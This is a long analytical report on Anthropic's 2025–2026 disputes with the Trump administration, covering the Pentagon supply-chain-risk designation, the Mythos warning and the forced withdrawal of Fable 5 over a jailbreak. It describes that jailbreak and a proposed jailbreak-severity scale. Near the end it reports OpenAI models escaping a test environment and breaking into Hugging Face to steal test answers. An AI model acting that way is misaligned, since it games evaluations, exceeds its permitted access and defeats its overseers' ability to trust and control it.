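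Anthropic could point to a good deal of cooperation with the Trump administration. Amodei attended an energy event with Trump in Pennsylvania in the summer of 2025 and joined him on a trip to Japan that autumn. The company backed the White House's AI Action Plan, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Even so, the White House left Amodei out of a September dinner for technology leaders and did not take him on Trump's state visit to Britain.

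### Clark, Sacks and the regulatory capture charge

In October 2025 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about technological optimism and "appropriate fear". He wrote that AI was "more akin to something grown than something made" and that companies were growing very powerful systems they did not fully understand. On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

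Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed with Sacks. Drawing on years of judging corporate claims, he concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That answers only part of Sacks's charge, because a company can sincerely want rules that also favour it. Whether the state laws favoured Anthropic depends on whom they covered, since a law that applied only to the largest developers would burden Anthropic and spare most startups.

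Some people who share Anthropic's fears also accuse it of hypocrisy. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the company's employees are genuinely concerned but thought the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem.

A couple of days after his first post, Sacks answered a Bloomberg column that had accused the administration of targeting Anthropic for its principles. He said the company's strategy had been "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". His accusation had shifted from commercial interest to partisanship.

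Amodei responded on 21 October with a conciliatory blog post. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, he pointed to the company's federal contracts, its support for the Action Plan and its hiring of former senior Trump officials. He quoted Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and added, "That perfectly captures our view." He did not change Anthropic's position on state laws.

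Amodei had therefore softened his manner but kept the same policy, so the following weeks were a rough test of whether tone mattered. On 4 December he met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington. A company spokesperson called the meetings "productive and substantive", but *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that the administration still saw Anthropic as a drag on its race with China. The softer tone may have helped him get meetings, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's view of the policy. On the day of the meetings, Anthropic's leaders were also negotiating a contract with the Pentagon, and those talks went badly wrong over the next three months.

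### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public record of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on emails and memos that both sides filed.

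In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) describes a CBS interview in which he said the company accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and he thought Congress should eventually set the limits.

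In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered that the clause be included in every AI contract. One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon refused to promise not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons that operated without human involvement. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, nevertheless said on the record in February that it had "no interest" in either, and noted that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

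The Pentagon's reasons had to do with control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander might then have to wait for a company's permission mid-operation. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which news reports connected to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use.

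Other defenders of the administration made the same argument under their own names. According to CGTN (2026), Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's agenda, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

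The argument is serious, because a military cannot easily depend on a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. But Anthropic could enforce its terms only through the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or shut the model down remotely. Officials could also have dealt with the uncertainty by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help them switch.

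### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's products in military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

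Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he began by stressing the importance of using AI to defend the United States. He recognized that the military made military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI.

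Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March, as court documents and Anthropic's own statements show. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), dated 5 March, that the designation letter had arrived the day before. No American company had received the label before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Press accounts give different dates for the designation. Kahn's article puts it in April, possibly because a federal appeals court refused to suspend it on 8 April. The judges in that case also dated Hegseth's determination to 3 March, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

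Hegseth declared in his post that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. But the formal designation letter covered only the use of Claude in the Pentagon's own contracts, as Amodei pointed out to customers.

### The leaked memo

On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, The Information published a message from Amodei to his staff. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump, had not given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation and had kept its red lines. He also accused OpenAI of accepting "safety theater" to placate its employees.

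According to Tangermann, in *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a fund that supports Trump, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Amodei offered no evidence that the donations affected the Pentagon's decision.

Amodei apologized for the memo's tone the next day, saying that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that he had written it within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts on 27 February. The memo cannot have caused the designation, because Hegseth had signed the determination the day before the leak, but it may have made a settlement harder to reach. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", and the emails in the court record stop that day. But the letter confirming the designation also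 arrived that day, and it alone could have ended the talks.

The harshest public attacks came from named officials, including Trump, Hegseth and Michael. Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" on X. The bluntest accusation of sabotage came from an anonymous administration official, who told Axios that the military could not trust that Claude wasn't "secretly carrying out Dario's agenda", as Tangermann reported. Michael had made a more formal version of that argument in a memo of 2 March, warning of "hidden biases or backdoors". Much of the earlier news coverage of the negotiations also relied on unnamed people, and both Michael and Amodei complained privately about the noise.

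### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to Kahn, the agreement let the military use OpenAI's models for "any lawful purpose". It also noted that existing American laws and policies did not allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The two companies' positions look similar unless the law changes or has a gap. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI's contract, by Kahn's description, relied on the law as it stood. Amodei told CBS that some of the surveillance he feared "actually isn't illegal", because nobody had found it useful before AI. On that view, a contract that relied only on the law would not cover that surveillance. If Parnell was right that mass surveillance was already illegal, the two contracts would differ much less in practice.

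OpenAI gave the Pentagon the term it wanted, and its leaders had donated to Trump and praised him, so its experience cannot show whether the concession, the donations or the praise mattered. OpenAI lost public support, as many users dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude.

### Two courts, two explanations

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and Anthropic challenged its use before Lin in California. The second, passed in 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions made under it. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech.

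Lin relied heavily on the order of events. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The private emails were courteous throughout. In one, Amodei offered his proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the argument had reached the newspapers. Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

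The government's lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Lin concluded that the only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust. She doubted that the distrust was genuine, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newer model.

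On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but reasoned that it still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

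Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the law's meaning because she thought Congress had aimed it at hostile actors who use deception. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, agreed with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

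The two courts considered somewhat different questions. The appeals judges looked at Anthropic's support for regulation when they rejected the free speech claim. Lin looked mainly at the company's decision to make the contract dispute public, and she also had to rule on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which were full of complaints about the company's attitude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

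### Tone, party, money or control

The government ended Anthropic's work for the Pentagon and tried to cut the company off from the rest of the government and from military contractors. These two actions may have had different causes.

The disagreement over control is enough to explain why the work ended. Officials objected to a private company having the power to act on its safety concerns, but they did not reject the concerns themselves. Hegseth called them understandable, and Parnell disavowed both uses. Hegseth's January memo applied to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon had asked for the clause before the dispute became public. Anthropic's courteous emails did not get it an exception.

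A contract dispute does not explain as well why Trump banned Anthropic from agencies with no part in national security, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with it at all. The government's own words point to Anthropic's public conduct. Amodei's public refusal, more than his tone, seems to have angered officials. His statement of 26 February was patriotic and fairly mild, and the punishment came a day later. Hegseth described the refusal as an attempt to "strong-arm" the military. If Amodei had refused privately, Anthropic might have lost only the contract. But Hegseth's ultimatum made the designation depend on the clause, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing, whatever Amodei had already said to the press.

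Party ties had not stopped the Pentagon from awarding Anthropic its agreement in July 2025, at least eight months after the Facebook post. They may have mattered once the quarrel began, by giving officials a ready explanation for the refusal. Officials who already saw Anthropic as left-wing could read its concern about surveillance as opposition to Trump. Trump's and Hegseth's posts describe it that way, though politicians often use such language whatever their real reasons.

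The evidence that donations help is weaker. Kahn notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, donated to Trump and appointed a Trump ally to the board, but failed to get the government to drop its antitrust case. Brendan Steinhauser, whose lobbying group supports AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that Anthropic had underestimated the influence of money and personal relationships. He thought the bigger problem was that other technology companies were willing to do what the administration wanted.

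Anthropic's refusal should have counted as a costly signal, since the company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Many AI researchers, including some at rival labs, admired the decision and saw it as a sacrifice, but officials doubted that it was one. Michael thought Anthropic was using the negotiations for "public relations", and the rush of new Claude users gave that suspicion some support.

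To separate these causes, it would help to know how the Pentagon treated a lab that was on good terms with Trump but publicly refused the same clause. Hegseth's remark that no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns suggests there was no such lab.

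## Claude Mythos and Fable, April to July 2026

In the months after its dispute with the Pentagon over who should control a model, Anthropic made two safety claims to the same administration. In April 2026, it warned that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release, and officials acted on the warning within days. In June, it told officials that a way around the safeguards on a related model, Claude Fable 5, was a minor problem, but they forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

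### The April warning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, explains why the company held Mythos Preview back. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic thought this ability would help defenders, but would also help attackers if everyone had it. The company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

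Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of releasing Mythos generally. The project gave 12 American technology and financial companies access to the model so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class "at scale" once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous output.

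About a week before the Mythos announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Amodei and the heads of other technology companies about AI security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed Trump's deregulation of AI, but he grew concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos (TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*).

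On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury and urged them to prepare their defences. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), some people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own, but Hassett made it sound like a deal with the government.

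The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks about Mythos that same day, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Neither was involved in Washington's quarrels, so their reaction suggests that the content of the warning was enough by itself to alarm them.

On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, and a Trump adviser said Wiles was there to hear Amodei out and determine which complaints were nonsense. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles had been receptive to Bessent's worries about the banks and had helped reopen contact with the company.

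The rest of the administration had not been won over. Kahn notes that Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing that month. One official told Axios that Anthropic was successfully using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

Amodei had apologized for the leaked memo in March, but his politics and policies were the same as in February, when Trump banned his company. The warning itself gave officials better reasons to listen. It concerned bank security, which was Bessent's responsibility, and Anthropic was giving up general sales of a finished product, which made the warning more credible. Government organizations were also among the model's outside testers. Agencies wanted access to the model too, so they had a reason to talk to Anthropic whether or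 not they trusted it. Some people still suspected a sales pitch. As late as 1 July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype".

### The cancelled May order

The alarm over Mythos also led the White House to draft an executive order on testing. Under the draft, AI companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release, so the government could check them for dangerous abilities. The text ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already on their way to Washington. He called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he disliked the draft and did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

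The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* explained the change using reports from *The Washington Post* and Politico. Between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each told Trump that the reviews could slow AI development. Sacks had left his White House job earlier in the year, and when officials briefed him on the draft, he indicated that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday, however, he began to argue that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice and that later administrations might abuse it. The next morning he called the president without telling his own staff.

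Bessent had been pressing the government to move faster on AI policy. He had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace and complained that a senior White House cyber official was part of the delay (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*). This time, three callers from outside the White House staff had more influence than the treasury secretary. Two of them, Musk and Zuckerberg, ran companies that build advanced AI and would have had to decide whether to submit their own models. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules for its own benefit. Musk and Zuckerberg had just as obvious an interest in avoiding rules, but there is no sign that Trump discounted their advice because of it.

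They were also telling him something he already believed. An official dismissed the order, telling Axios that only the "doomers" wanted it. That was inaccurate, since Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had broadly supported it.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It allowed companies to give the government early access for up to 30 days and again barred compulsory licensing. The calls had therefore delayed the order by about two weeks and may have reduced the time for testing, though the shorter period may instead have resulted from other companies' lobbying for a 14-day limit.

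### Amazon's call and the 90-minute deadline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

By then national security officials had a new grievance against Anthropic. The company had given the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration had approved the list. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the longer list had damaged officials' trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export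 controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off the South Korean company's access when the government asked.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's most advanced models. Politico's source said instead that the report came about because the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's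 Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about much of what happened next. Most of the competing accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, including for its article *They screwed us*, and to Fortune over the following weeks. Sacks gave the administration's version of the refusal under his own name.

| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" the order of 2 June | The government explicitly approved the release |
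| First contact on 12 June | Officials spent hours early that day trying to get Fable withdrawn | A call came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| Amodei's response | He did not make himself available | He was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| The jailbreak | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the problem |

The timing affects how Amodei's decision looks. If officials had been explaining their concerns since the morning, he had time to reconsider and chose not to. If he had 90 minutes and no details, he had little to go on beyond Amazon's report to his company, which had not persuaded him that the problem was serious. Both sides agree that he argued the jailbreak was narrow and left the model up. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent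 told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required government permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who had set up a script to detect the shutoff, lost access to Fable at 9:59 p.m.

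That evening, Anthropic called the episode "a misunderstanding" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that new releases would practically stop if every lab had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak. It also repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law. The post further irritated the administration, which thought Anthropic was brushing off Amazon's report.

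### Katie Moussouris and the open letter

Anthropic also sent Amazon's report for an outside opinion to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She had worked at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked for the sort of help that software defenders need every day.

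Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, pointed out on X that Moussouris listed her pronouns on her profile and that her photograph showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. "These people really just don't get it," he wrote of Anthropic. Chris Krebs had also vouched for her, which did not help. Trump had fired Krebs, then a senior cybersecurity official, in November 2020 for contradicting his claims of election fraud. Axios reported that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

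Budowich complained about her politics but did not dispute her reading of the report. Republicans in the survey experiments also gave lower ratings to scientists who seemed to lean left. But her politics can't have caused the export controls, because Lutnick's letter arrived before her opinion became public. At most, choosing her made officials less willing to reconsider.

On 14 June, security experts published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort, and more than 100 experts eventually signed. They argued that the jailbreak only let users check code for security flaws, which other models could also do, including a freely available Chinese one. According to SC Media, they also wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting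 weaknesses.

That last argument was an awkward defence of Anthropic, which had cited Mythos's unusual skill to justify restricting it and still said two weeks later that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model. An official who believed the letter could reasonably wonder whether the April warning had been exaggerated. Officials kept the controls on Fable for another 16 days, even though a large group of experts supported Moussouris's view. A reviewer with Republican friends probably wouldn't have got the controls lifted that weekend either.

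### New negotiators and the G7 lunch

Amodei spent the weekend on the phone to officials, without success, then let colleagues take over. Anthropic sent three technical staff to Washington: Logan Graham, who assesses the risks of its models, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Nicholas Carlini, a prominent security researcher. They were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The first round of talks ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, later led the negotiations.

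Kahn saw the change as an attempt to make the dispute less personal. Anthropic had already tried to look friendlier to Republicans. After the Pentagon fight it had hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with good connections to Trump. It had also recruited Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House.

On 17 June Trump, Bessent and Lutnick had lunch in Évian, France, with other G7 leaders and about a dozen technology executives. Sam Altman sat beside Trump, and Amodei sat across the table next to the French president. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and to exclude China from their chip trade. Altman proposed an international forum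 for agreeing on testing standards. The lunch produced no binding commitments, but Trump called the meeting "excellent" at a press conference, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reported.

Trump later told Axios that he might have considered Anthropic a national security threat "a week ago", but no longer did. He had found Amodei "nice" and "smart", and said he had responded quickly and "very responsibly", though Trump's officials had been telling reporters that Amodei was hard to reach and dismissive. Amodei may have made a better impression in person than on the phone to Bessent. He had also framed his proposal around American leadership, which Trump was likely to enjoy hearing. But by then Anthropic had obeyed the order and sent its staff to Washington, so Trump had reasons to praise Amodei other than his manner. Trump would not rule out using the Defense Production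 Act against the company if it stopped cooperating.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

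It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic and the officials had no such scale on 12 June, when they disagreed over whether the jailbreak was minor or a threat to national security.

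Anthropic's technical case had also grown stronger. The company said that every model it tested, including a small one from the previous year, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, Fable was well protected when the government forced it offline, and the filter may have mattered mainly as a concession. Officials had asked Amodei on 12 June to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and they got a fix, which was closer to their demand than any change of negotiator. But the lunch, the new envoys and the filter all came within a fortnight, so nobody can separate their effects.

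### Why officials doubted the reassurance

In Calvert's model of biased advice, an adviser who warns about nearly everything is most persuasive when he says there is nothing to fear. Anthropic warns more than most labs, so the model seems to predict that officials would believe its reassurances about Fable.

Suppose an official who had heard from Amazon thought there was a 50% chance that the jailbreak was serious. The alarmist in the earlier example reassured her about only 1% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, so if he called the jailbreak minor, her estimate should fall to about 2% (1 ÷ 41). But she might expect a company that had launched the model three days earlier to call, say, 90% of serious jailbreaks and all harmless ones minor. Its reassurance should then lower her estimate only to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9), and she would want the model offline almost as much as before.

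The second calculation describes Anthropic's position better. Anthropic's reputation for alarm comes from what it says about AI in general and about models it has not released. Whenever it puts a model on sale, it tells the public that the model is safe enough to use, so its reassurances about its own products are common. It also had an obvious financial stake, since investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it had filed to sell shares to the public.

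Amazon's warning looked more like a statement against its own interest, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But Amazon was also a rival, and Trump described it to Axios as "a competitor and a part owner". An official who gave more weight to the competition would have had reason to discount what Jassy said.

Anthropic's earlier warnings also counted against it. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from abilities that the company had spent two months calling dangerous. An official told Politico, in a remark Kahn quotes, that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. The official had believed the April warning and was applying it to the next model.

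The two claims were compatible, since Mythos could be dangerous while this jailbreak unlocked nothing dangerous. One official told Axios that other labs' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. By that standard, a jailbroken Fable that did only what those models could do should not have been a threat either. The remaining worry was that the next jailbreak would unlock more. British government testers had reported "substantial progress" towards one that worked much more broadly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. A cautious official could therefore accept every technical statement in Anthropic's post and still want Fable withdrawn.

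Officials talked mostly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that nothing would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access. Another source said it might be enough for Anthropic to change its attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy" (Axios). These comments are unusually direct evidence that Anthropic's manner mattered, but they come from anonymous people defending a drastic decision.

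Much of what officials called attitude was a refusal to do what they asked. Amodei had been courteous to the Pentagon in private and still lost that contract when he would not sign the clause, so a more deferential refusal would probably not have saved Fable. His manner may have affected how quickly officials gave up on persuasion and how harsh a measure they chose, but even that is uncertain because they were also thinking about the South Korean company and hearing from the National Security Agency.

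### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said at the time that he could not tell whether the export controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Two weeks later the administration's treatment of OpenAI gave some support to the second explanation.

After OpenAI showed officials its plans for a new model, GPT-5.6, they asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model's strongest version had found flaws in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own, which put it below OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that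 two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had raised concerns anyway.

OpenAI had praised and donated to Trump, and it had not spent the spring warning that its latest model was too dangerous to release. Officials still did not take its word that GPT-5.6 was safe to sell, so party, tone and a history of warnings cannot fully explain why they doubted Anthropic. More likely, they had become nervous about any model with strong hacking skills and wanted to test it before trusting the seller.

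Anthropic received a legal order that threatened criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request, which it described as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. OpenAI objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. Officials tolerated this from OpenAI, which had already done what they asked, whereas Amodei had objected while Fable was still online.

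Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI. The request came before the launch, so agreeing meant a delay, while Amodei would have had to take a product away from customers who had just started using it. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic. The day after Fable went offline, one person told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

The government's testing centre examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", citing the order of 2 June. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*,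 quote a legal scholar who called the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime", and other critics who warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour the companies they liked.

OpenAI's cooperation did not save it much time in this case. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited launch, while Fable was unavailable to its users for 19 days.

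## Four lab leaders call for a slowdown, September to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the new GPT-5.6 and a more capable research model, had escaped from a test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Two months later four lab leaders with very different relationships to Trump called for slower AI development: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds the Grok models. Their calls are the closest case so far to several messengers giving the same officials the same message.

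### The employees' statement

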